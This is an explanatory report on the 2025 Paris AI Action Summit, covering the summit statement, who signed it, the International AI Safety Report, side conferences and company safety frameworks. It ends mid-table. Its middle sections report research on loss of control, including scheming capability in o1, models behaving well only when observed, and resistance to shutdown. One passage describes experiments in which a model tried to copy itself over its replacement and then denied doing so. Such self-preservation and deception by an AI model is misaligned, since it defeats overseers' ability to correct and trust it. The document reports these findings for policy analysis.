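# How AI safety researchers and advocates responded to the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

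## What had safety researchers expected of the Paris summit, and what did it produce?

France hosted the AI Action Summit, with India as co-chair, at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Heads of state and government, company executives, researchers and civil society groups from more than 100 countries attended. It was the third in a series of international AI summits, after one hosted by the UK at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and one hosted by South Korea and the UK in Seoul in May 2024. The Bletchley summit had centred on AI safety, which here means preventing severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models (frontier AI). Such harm could come from people misusing the models or from loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

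When people working on AI safety came to Paris, two promises made in Seoul were due. Governments had said they would work on proposals for risk thresholds, the levels of danger or capability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Sixteen companies had said they would publish safety frameworks describing how they would test models for severe risks and what they would do if they found any.

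### What Bletchley Park and Seoul had settled

At Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a short text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one source. The declaration created no obligations, but its signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and use it to inform their domestic policies. The British government also reported two more practical results to the UK Parliament. One was a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which grew into the International AI Safety Report. The other was the first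 AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the British and Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. According to the archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it planned to stay below them. If no mitigation could keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. The commitments were voluntary, but outsiders could check on the day of the summit whether each company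 had published a framework.

The governments made a looser promise. Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) on 22 May. They wrote that they planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks from frontier AI would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. Their two examples were a model that could give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

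The UK government's press notice, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, presented the ministers' statement as the first agreement between countries to develop shared thresholds. The statement itself used the much less definite words "plan" and "ambition". China took part in the Seoul discussions but did not sign it.

### Why France widened the agenda

President Emmanuel Macron put a special envoy, Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive with a doctorate in AI, in charge of the preparations. In July 2024, she explained the change of name from "safety" to "action" on the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024), a discussion forum. She praised the earlier summits for bringing people together and agreeing voluntary commitments, but said that "at some point you need to stop just doing incremental voluntary commitments" and that Paris should bring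 practical results. She thought the word "safety" tended to focus attention on risks and keep people from being "on the front foot". Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and frontier models meant little to most citizens, in her view, whereas cancer detection, education and climate mattered to them. Governments in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia wanted computing power, data and training so that they could take part in AI at all.

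France wanted no new commitments, but Bouverot did not propose dropping those made in Seoul. France would "take stock of what has been agreed". When the host pointed out that nobody checks voluntary commitments, Bouverot answered that the way forward was technical standards, with companies publishing how well they met them.

According to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the summit's official aims were to give many users access to independent, safe and reliable AI, to make AI more environmentally friendly, and to make its global governance effective and inclusive. The organisers divided the work into five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under "Trust in AI". The outline of that theme in the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes safety and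 security as "central to trust". It covers cyber security, serious risks from malicious use, the manipulation of information, discrimination, and a review of companies' existing commitments, but does not mention loss of control.

That omission was deliberate. Shortly before the summit, Bouverot said there was no evidence yet of AI escaping human control, and described the period of the Bletchley meeting as something of a science fiction moment. In her introduction to the press kit, she wrote of demystifying AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality". Banners in the Grand Palais read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. As the summit opened, Bouverot was milder, as quoted in The News' *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation* (2025): "We don't want to spend our time talking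 only about the risks."

France also had a strategic reason, which Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, had set out half a year earlier in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024). He wrote that a French government commission, co-chaired by Bouverot, had largely dismissed frontier risks as hype. The commission suspected that safety rules would keep out new competitors and leave AI to the companies that already dominated it, most of them American. It thought a US order that cloud providers report foreign customers who train powerful models looked like an attempt to slow down rivals. France had its own challenger to protect, Mistral. Pouget thought the French vision of openness could appeal to many countries, but warned that walking back earlier agreements on risk, which France had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, was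 more likely to antagonise allies than to persuade them.

### What safety groups asked for

Safety researchers had low expectations by the start of February. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, said people concerned about safety believed the organisers had made it a lower priority. Two organisations still wrote detailed proposals and tried to fit them to the French emphasis on action.

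The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, addressed its final list of recommendations to Macron and Bouverot on 6 February. *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025) uses Macron's headings of science, solutions and standards. Under science, FLI wanted a session for independent experts to discuss how likely loss of control over AI was and how to reduce the risk. It also proposed a live demonstration of a dangerous capability, such as political persuasion, and a joint test of one advanced model by the safety institutes of two countries. Under solutions, it wanted time in the ministers' session for Chinese officials and researchers to present their work, arguing that no shared solution would hold without both China and the United States.

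FLI's most far-reaching requests concerned standards. It asked governments to agree on red lines for five risks: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks, and deception. It also wanted France to obtain and publish the companies' safety frameworks well before the summit, so that others had time to examine them, and to persuade the leading companies to accept independent verification of their systems. FLI did not object to the rest of the French programme. It supported a foundation for public interest AI and suggested that later summits run on two tracks, one for the governance of general-purpose AI and one for its wider public uses.

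The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, focused on the governments' unfinished task from Seoul. In CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, Eva Behrens and Bengüsu Özcan drew on the example of industries such as aviation and civil nuclear power, where countries define acceptable risk internationally and national regulators apply the definition. They proposed that the summit do the same for advanced AI on an interim basis. A model would count as particularly risky if it could help with biological synthesis, replicate itself, or alter and improve its own code. The test would also include an upper limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. The EU's AI Act already used a figure of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a US executive order under President Biden had used 10<sup>26</sup>. Countries would also agree on definitions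 of terms such as "alignment" and "control" and commit to creating national AI regulators by the end of 2025.

Behrens and Özcan acknowledged the uncertainty about where the thresholds belonged, but argued that radiology and food safety had faced the same problem, and that where data are thin, regulators adopt expert consensus as a provisional limit and revise it later. This is a fair argument for starting to set thresholds, but it leaves open how two laboratories would agree that a given model "can replicate itself", since the proposed thresholds were descriptions without measurements. CFG left the measurements to later expert work, roughly the work that the ministers in Seoul had said they would start.

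### What the summit statement contains

The summit's main diplomatic product was a six-paragraph text, the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" (the summit statement). Diplomats had nearly finished it before the summit began. On 7 February, one day after FLI published its final list, the secretariat of the Council of the European Union sent delegations a version whose safety paragraph matches the final one word for word. The main substantive change after that was in the governance paragraph, where a sentence taking note of discussions in other international forums replaced one about mapping existing areas of AI governance.

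In the final text of the AI Action Summit (2025), the signatories named six priorities:

- access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- innovation without market concentration;
- good effects on jobs and labour markets;
- sustainability "for people and the planet";
- international cooperation on governance.

The summit produced some concrete steps. Nine countries, including France, Germany, India, Kenya and Nigeria, founded a platform and incubator for public interest AI, which is fairly close to the foundation that FLI had supported. The signatories welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and planned a network of observatories on AI and work. They also reaffirmed plans for a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations.

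Several commentators misdescribed the summit statement when they wrote that safety had vanished. Laura Caroli, in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the concept "seems to have disappeared from the official summit documents". *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, took the same view and welcomed the change. But the words "safe" and "safety" occur six times in the statement. Its fifth paragraph opens by making the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". In the same paragraph, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and add, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there."

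Nothing follows from that sentence, though. The signatories did not ask whether the companies had kept their commitments, which fell due that week, and they set no date for finding out. The word "risks" occurs once, in a promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", that is, to the reliability of what people read and see. Risk thresholds are missing, and so are loss of control, frontier AI, dangerous weapons and any mention of severe or catastrophic harm. The International AI Safety Report is missing as well, although the ministers in Seoul had looked forward to its publication before Paris and it had appeared in January. (The scientific panel in the text is a separate UN body.)

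Giulia Torchio of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, gave a more accurate assessment. She wrote in *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) that the declaration contained "no substantial commitments to AI safety". Of the 27 countries that had agreed in Seoul to propose thresholds, 21 signed the declaration nine months later, though it contains neither a proposal nor a new deadline.

### Who signed and who refused

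Press counts of the signatories differ. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives 58 countries, while Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives 61. The French presidency attached the official list to its own version, the *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), dated 11 February 2025. That list has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The presidency's press office caused part of the confusion. Its English release of the same date, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 numbered signatories. Estonia appears twice and Cambodia is missing, so the release has only 57 countries, and neither list has 61. The other signatories are bodies such as UNESCO, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face.

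China signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom, home to the first AI safety institutes and to much of frontier AI development, did not. According to Caroli, a British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Reuters reported that a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. The comment to the Financial Times overlaps with safety researchers' objections to the statement, but it is too brief to show whether the government had in mind loss of control or more familiar threats such as cyberattacks.

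Washington gave no official reason, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. Caroli reports that it was uncomfortable with the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Torchio also lists objections to the role of the UN and to references to existential risk. The last objection is hard to reconcile with the documents, because neither the 7 February version nor the final one mentions existential risk. If the Americans did object to such a passage, it had been removed by 7 February.

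Vice President JD Vance, who led the American delegation, told the leaders' session that hasty legislation could kill AI, and urged Europeans to approach the technology with optimism instead of regulation. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act and its data protection law, and said that the United States would work with partners while keeping its lead. At the next summit, held in India a year later, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, summed up the position by saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Dawn.

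## What did researchers present at the events around the summit?

Governments left loss of control out of the summit statement, but researchers discussed it at several events in and around Paris that week. They had a common text in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which the UK government published on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the summit opened. Two conferences met on 6 and 7 February: IASEAI '25 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, and the Science Days in the suburb of Palaiseau. Government safety institutes and their Chinese counterpart also held smaller meetings.

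### What the International AI Safety Report contains

The UK asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, to chair the review that countries had agreed to support at Bletchley Park. Thirty governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of the review's advisory panel. China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the United States nominated an official from its Department of Commerce, and France nominated Guillaume Avrin of its national AI coordination office. Including the writers and senior advisers, 96 experts took part. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* rounded this up to 100. The experts included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have long warned about losing control of AI, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, known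 for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Zhipu and other companies reviewed the text, but the writers made the final decisions about its content. Their task was to summarise the evidence without recommending policies.

Bengio and his co-authors group the risks by how the harm comes about. Malicious use covers fake content, the manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable answers, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks, which come from the spread of AI through society, are job losses, market concentration, energy use, violations of privacy and copyright, and the gap between the few countries that develop AI and the rest. Several of these were French priorities for the summit, so the organisers could not have ignored the report on the grounds that it dealt only with catastrophe.

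The experts disagreed about how fast AI would advance, and wrote that progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. They estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and the amount of training data 2.5-fold. If the trend continued, some models would use 100 times as much training compute by the end of 2026 as the largest model of 2023, but the experts did not agree on how much more capable this would make the models.

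The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced results from a new model, o3. Before publication, Bengio added a note saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had thought out of reach until recently. Part of the gain came from letting the model compute for longer on each problem. Results in 2025 supported those who had expected fast progress. Leading systems reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions that year, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*, which covers the report's second edition.

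### How the experts assessed loss of control

The experts treat loss of control as hypothetical. It could happen passively, if people delegate decisions to systems that are too fast or too opaque to supervise. Most of the research concerns an active form, in which a system works against human oversight. Bengio and his co-authors assess that danger by asking two questions.

The first is whether future systems will be able to undermine control. Researchers have proposed ten relevant capabilities, including deception, persuasion, offensive hacking, self-replication, and situational awareness (a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances). Nobody knows which combination would be enough. The experts agreed that existing models fell well short, but they saw modest advances. Outside testers commissioned by OpenAI reported that its o1 model had the basic capabilities for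 simple "scheming", or pursuing goals by evading oversight.

The second question is whether a system would use such capabilities. Somebody might instruct it to, or it might be misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against the intentions of its developers and users. Two kinds of training failure can cause this:

- In goal misspecification, the feedback rewards the wrong thing. In one experiment, people with little time rated a model's summaries of texts. Training on their ratings made the summaries more convincing and less accurate, and some contained invented quotations that the raters took for real ones.
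- In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is right but the system learns the wrong lesson from it. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game, where the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old place.

More feedback and more varied examples usually reduce the second problem. But a system with situational awareness could learn to behave well only while somebody is watching. The experts called this a theoretical possibility, with little evidence on how likely it is in practice.

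Some mathematical models of goal-directed systems also imply that most goals are easier to achieve without an overseer who might interfere, so a capable system with the wrong goal would tend to resist control. Even a machine that only has to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off. The experts pointed out a serious weakness in this work. Some of the key mathematical models falsely assume that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in any of the possible ways, and it is unclear in what sense today's AI models have goals at all.

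The group remained split on the likelihood of loss of control within several years. Some members thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the stakes were high. They also differed on the consequences. Some took the possibility of human extinction seriously, but the text also cites computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

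Bouverot therefore had good grounds for saying that there was no evidence yet of AI escaping human control, but the experts disagreed with her about what to do in the meantime. They described an "evidence dilemma", a choice between acting early on measures that may prove useless and waiting for proof that may come too late. As an example of sudden change, they cited students' use of AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. They wrote that if loss of control is a real danger, preventing it will take a lot of technical work in advance.

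### What the experts said about safeguards

Bengio and his co-authors concluded that no existing method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. Developers train models on examples designed to make them misbehave, but attackers still get round the resulting defences with low to moderate effort. Tests for dangerous capabilities are mostly spot checks that miss hazards because test conditions differ from real use. Developers understand little about how their own models work internally. Companies tell outsiders little about their systems, and competition gives them a reason to spend less on safety.

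The experts' list of open research questions included "What are sensible risk thresholds to trigger mitigations?", which relates directly to the promise that governments had made in Seoul. The ministers' scientific advisers did not yet know what the thresholds should be, which partly excuses the governments for not making a proposal in Paris.

The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared a year later, before the summit in India. More than 100 experts contributed, again under Bengio. They narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and aimed to complement broader assessments, including those of the UN's new scientific panel.

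### Where Bengio presented the report

Bengio presented the report on 6 February at the École normale supérieure, a university in central Paris, according to The Standard's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). He said that the cheap and capable model released in January by the Chinese company DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety", and that he did not know how people would get through this without government intervention. He was most scared that humanity could disappear within ten years.

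Bengio spoke again on 11 February, the summit's second day, at an event organised by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique with Microsoft and the association Impact AI. According to a summary of the discussion, *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (Van de Blankevoort, 2025), he spoke of "self-preservation" and described recent experiments in which a model read that a new version would replace it, tried to copy itself over that version, and then denied having done so.

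In both talks, Bengio went further than the report he had chaired, which carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the chair's own views. In the report, the experts caution that a word like "scheming" does not imply a human-like mind, and that researchers have mainly studied hidden misalignment in artificial settings. Neither point refutes Bengio, but listeners who took his talks for the consensus of the 96 experts would have thought that consensus more alarming than it was.

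The report's role at the summit itself is less clear. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that it "was presented at the AI Action Summit in Paris", without naming a session. The two talks with a known time and place were both outside the official venue, the Grand Palais. The New Zealand computer scientist Alistair Knott wrote in *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report* that it was supposed to inform the discussions in Paris, but "that didn't happen!" The French minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, and her British counterpart, however, had written in a joint foreword that the report laid the foundation for important discussions at the summit.

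### IASEAI '25

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI was founded as a non-profit in 2024, with Stuart Russell as president. It aims to ensure that AI systems are "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically", a much stricter standard than reducing risk. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended a $1.85 million grant for the association's general support in February 2025, according to FLI's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025). FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, was one of the main speakers at the association's first conference.

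Hinton, who had won the Nobel Prize in physics a few months earlier, gave his keynote by video link. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* reports that he argued that language models come close to understanding the way people do. He said the models adjust the meaning of each word to its context, as if words were flexible Lego blocks, rather than storing sentences. He answered critics who call the models mere auto-complete by saying that human memory also reconstructs the past and sometimes gets it wrong.

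Hinton then said he expected AI systems to overtake people, because they can share trillions of bits at once, whereas people pass on knowledge slowly and in small pieces. He called this a "very scary conclusion". But this argument is about ability, and a system could learn faster than any person and still do as it was told. The case for danger therefore also needs a reason to expect misalignment.

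Knott's slides, *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, record the main points of Tegmark's talk on policy. Tegmark said that everyone wants AI for healthcare, that nobody wants robot overlords, and that "tool AI" can deliver the benefits without AGI. He thought that AGI was not far off, that nobody knew how to control it, and that its competence made it dangerous whether or not it was conscious or evil. He compared AI companies with drug makers, who cannot tell the US regulator that their next product is inevitable. He thought China and the United States were in a "suicide race", and that each had a selfish interest in stopping AGI at home first and then agreeing on rules with the other.

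The plan is weakest where it separates tools from AGI. The same general-purpose model can already give medical advice and look for flaws in code, and companies were investing heavily in agents that carry out long tasks alone. A regulator would need a measurable way to tell a tool from AGI. The comparison with medicines has a similar problem, because drug regulators rely on clinical trials, while AI testers had only spot checks. Tegmark could answer that the burden of proof would then fall on the companies, and that a model nobody can test should stay off the market. That position is consistent, though most companies would fight such a rule.

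Other speakers at IASEAI '25 were more concerned with harm that was already happening. The economist Joseph Stiglitz said the main problems with AI were social and political, because companies' interests differ from society's. He feared growing inequality and the dominance of a single company, and wanted rules to protect reliable information as a public good. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, argued that an online system that "rewards lying" was helping autocrats win elections, and held the AI researchers in the audience partly responsible. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, warned that more efficient models might increase total energy use, just as better roads bring more traffic. She wanted regulators to make companies fully disclose their energy sources and emissions.

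According to Knott's notes, Tegmark asked for a limit on what companies may build, while Stiglitz, Ressa and Crawford asked for control over how companies use what they already have. These demands differ in emphasis but are compatible, and all four speakers wanted governments to regulate AI companies.

Some talks covered what governments and researchers could do immediately. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, acknowledged that nobody yet knew which limits and standards to impose. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, she wanted governments to build the legal capacity to act before they knew. This is a practical answer to the evidence dilemma, because a government that can inspect and license AI does not have to decide in advance what to forbid.

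Evi Micha spoke about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers use the comparisons to train a model. The usual method gives every answer a score r and assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability e<sup>r(A)</sup> / (e<sup>r(A)</sup> + e<sup>r(B)</sup>). Developers then look for the scores that best fit people's choices. Micha treated this as a kind of election and tested it against principles from social choice theory, the mathematics of voting. The method failed some basic ones, and she proposed new rules for learning the scores. The result matters even if humans never lose control of AI, because it concerns whose preferences a model learns when people disagree.

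On the last day, the association issued a ten-point call to action addressed to lawmakers, academics and the public. It urged them to recognize how significant recent developments in AI were, prevent AI from disrupting institutions and society, and increase publicly funded research. It also called for global cooperation and for binding safety standards, which went well beyond anything in the summit statement.

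The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that attended, argued in *IASEAI '25* (2025) that the conference mostly reached people who already agreed and that the debate had to include people who were sceptical of regulation. The association has kept its following. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries came to its second conference, at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris in 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. The association still drew funding from FLI, which recommended a further $1.95 million in July 2026.

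### The Science Days

The summit's own scientific programme opened with the conference "AI, Science and Society" at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, led by Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher and statistician, and the French statistician Eric Moulines. Its theme was collective intelligence. This approach holds that researchers should study how large numbers of people and machines interact, whereas the standard argument about loss of control begins with one very capable system and its goals. The two approaches can overlap. Micha's work on combining many people's preferences, for example, would have suited either conference.

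Knott had the impression that the Science Days attracted more opponents of regulation than IASEAI did. His example was Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. According to Knott's slides, LeCun called AI regulation "medieval" and said that Europe "has nothing to offer" cutting-edge AI research. These fragments come from one attendee's notes, without context, and are weak evidence of the mood of a two-day conference.

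### The safety institutes and the Chinese event

About ten countries had AI safety institutes by then, and some of these institutes took part in a workshop during the summit week. Knott heard speakers from the United States and France there. He noted criticism of the summit as "a wasted opportunity", but not who made it. Speakers wanted to hear more about the International AI Safety Report, and thought AI companies should have presented their safety procedures for others to criticise. They also asked whether an institute should be a company's partner or its adversary.

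Denise Wong, co-director of Singapore's institute, acknowledged at the 11 February event where Bengio spoke that the institutes were only beginning to develop a common language for testing and had "very few established processes". Van de Blankevoort reports that Natasha Crampton of Microsoft said at the same event that she could count on one or two hands the companies well established in testing other firms' AI. Few people could therefore have carried out the independent verification that FLI wanted.

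The OECD scheduled the launch of a framework for companies to report how they apply the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI for 7 February, according to its *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025). The framework is a modest step towards comparable information and resembles the public reporting that Bouverot had favoured, but companies take part voluntarily. Audrey Plonk of the OECD also wanted to extend the organisation's tracking of AI incidents to the whole world, because otherwise the OECD could not measure anything useful.

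China's counterpart to the safety institutes also held an event, where Chinese researchers could present their work to foreign specialists, although FLI had wanted them to present it to ministers. Knott reports that the organisers invited Tegmark and Duncan Cass-Beggs, who both argued for cooperation between China and the United States. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University and a senior adviser to Bengio's report, spoke seriously about studying and reducing hazards, and suggested more AI scholarships for developing countries. Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the report's panel, thought the UN could coordinate the international initiatives. Another speaker, Shan Weixing, explained China's AI laws, some of which borrow from the EU's AI Act.

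## Did the companies publish the safety frameworks they had promised?

Ten of the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul had published a safety framework by the end of the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, although xAI's was only a draft. France's Mistral AI was among the six that had not. Several of the companies that published have since weakened or dropped the most important promise in their frameworks, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous.

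### What a framework had to contain

The commitments, as archived by AGORA, have eight numbered paragraphs, and the first five cover risk management. Companies would assess risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would explain how they had chosen their risk thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. They would also describe their safeguards, including security for the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). Each company would set out what it would do when a model reached a threshold, with the promise to stop as the last resort.

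The other three paragraphs concern accountability. Companies would assign staff and resources to the work, report publicly on how they were carrying it out, and explain what part governments, academics and other outsiders played in checking it. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The text also states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Companies could change their approach as the science developed, but had to explain why publicly. These terms applied only to frontier models, so a smaller developer could argue that none of its models qualified. Every signatory had still promised to publish a framework.

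### Who had published by the summit

The UK government arranged a conference in San Francisco in November 2024 for developers to set out details of their frameworks. Six companies published their first frameworks in the month of the Paris summit.

| Company | First framework | Position on 11 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Version 2.0, from October 2024 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | First version, labelled "beta" |
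| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Version 2.0, from February 2025 |
| Naver | 2024 | Published |
| Magic (signed after Seoul) | 2024 | Published |
| Meta | February 2025 | Published |
| G42 | February 2025 | Published |
| Cohere | February 2025 | Published |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Published |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Published |
| xAI | February 2025 | Draft only |
| IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None | Not published |

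METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and introduced the idea of such safety frameworks in 2023, lists them in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. According to the list, IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection is not on the list, although its co-founder Reid Hoffman welcomed the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* and said the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework in Paris.

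In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster and AI analyst Peter Wildeford argued that the deadline had worked. He applauded the new documents from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and noted that voluntary commitments now covered every top company investing billions of dollars in AI. The timing supports him, since six first frameworks in one month are unlikely to be a coincidence. Microsoft also writes that its framework has its "genesis" in the Seoul commitments.

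Wildeford was less happy about Mistral, France's "national champion", whose framework was "nowhere to be seen". He was more worried that nobody seemed to care, because voluntary commitments work only if people shame the companies that break them. The French hosts were well placed to do so, but RUSI observed that the summit programme included no follow-up on the frameworks.

### How Microsoft's framework works

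Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is a useful example because it sets out a fixed sequence of tests and decisions:

1. Microsoft screens any model that it expects to have frontier capabilities, and any model whose initial training takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The screening uses standard tests of six general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering. Microsoft repeats it at least every six months.
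2. If a model shows a significant jump beyond the best existing models in one of these abilities, or beats them in most, Microsoft examines it for three dangerous capabilities. These are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy.
3. Testers try to bring out everything the model can do, for example by giving it extra training or tools, as a determined attacker might. They also consider how much it adds to what people can already do with other available tools.
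4. Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each capability. It may release a model rated low or medium with ordinary safeguards.
5. A high rating requires security strong enough to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders, including encrypted weights and restricted access. Microsoft also adds protections such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for abuse and releasing it in phases.
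6. Testers assess the model again. If the rating is still above medium, they need further safeguards. If Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce a risk, it promises to pause both development and deployment. Company executives make the final decision on release.

The autonomy levels are fairly concrete. A low-rated model can do a few basic tasks that take a person less than an hour, and a medium-rated one can do a few hours' work but needs help with complex errors. A high-rated model can either do several days of varied work and correct its own mistakes, or do the vast majority of coding as well as an expert. A critical-rated model could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

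Microsoft's levels for weapons are much vaguer. A model rates high if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with a general scientific education who wants to make a known weapon, but Microsoft does not define how much uplift is meaningful. Read literally, the screening step lets through a model that only equals the best existing ones, even if those are already dangerous.

A year later, some of the dangers were no longer hypothetical. Microsoft's examples of a high cyber risk include a model that helps attackers find new chains of unknown software flaws. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and wrote working attacks without human guidance.

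### Where Amazon, Meta and xAI drew the line

The other new frameworks differ on what counts as too dangerous and on what the company will do in response. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the relevant passages as they stood in December 2025.

Amazon sets critical thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. If a model crosses a threshold and Amazon's safeguards cannot adequately reduce the risk, the company will not deploy the model until it has found better safeguards. It does not promise to stop developing the model, although the Seoul commitment also covered development. This matters because someone could steal a model even if the company never releases it.

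Meta described specific catastrophic scenarios, such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network, and asked how much a model would help someone carry them out. Meta said it would not release a model that provided significant help, and would stop developing one that would "uniquely enable" a scenario if it could not reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", a model would not reach the second threshold if it added nothing to what a rival's model already made possible. Meta's thresholds covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not loss of control.

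xAI replaced its draft in August 2025 with a text that includes numerical limits. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Outsiders can check these limits, as the Seoul text required, but a model that lies 49% of the time would pass. Microsoft and Meta have the opposite problem, since their thresholds describe real dangers that are hard to measure.

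### How outsiders scored the frameworks

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI. It scores twelve companies from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores are based on what each company had put in writing, with firm promises scoring higher than phrases like "may consider". Identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process have equal weight. The table sets the results beside METR's record of which frameworks contain thresholds and promises to stop.

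| Company | Capability thresholds | Promise to halt deployment | Promise to halt development | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
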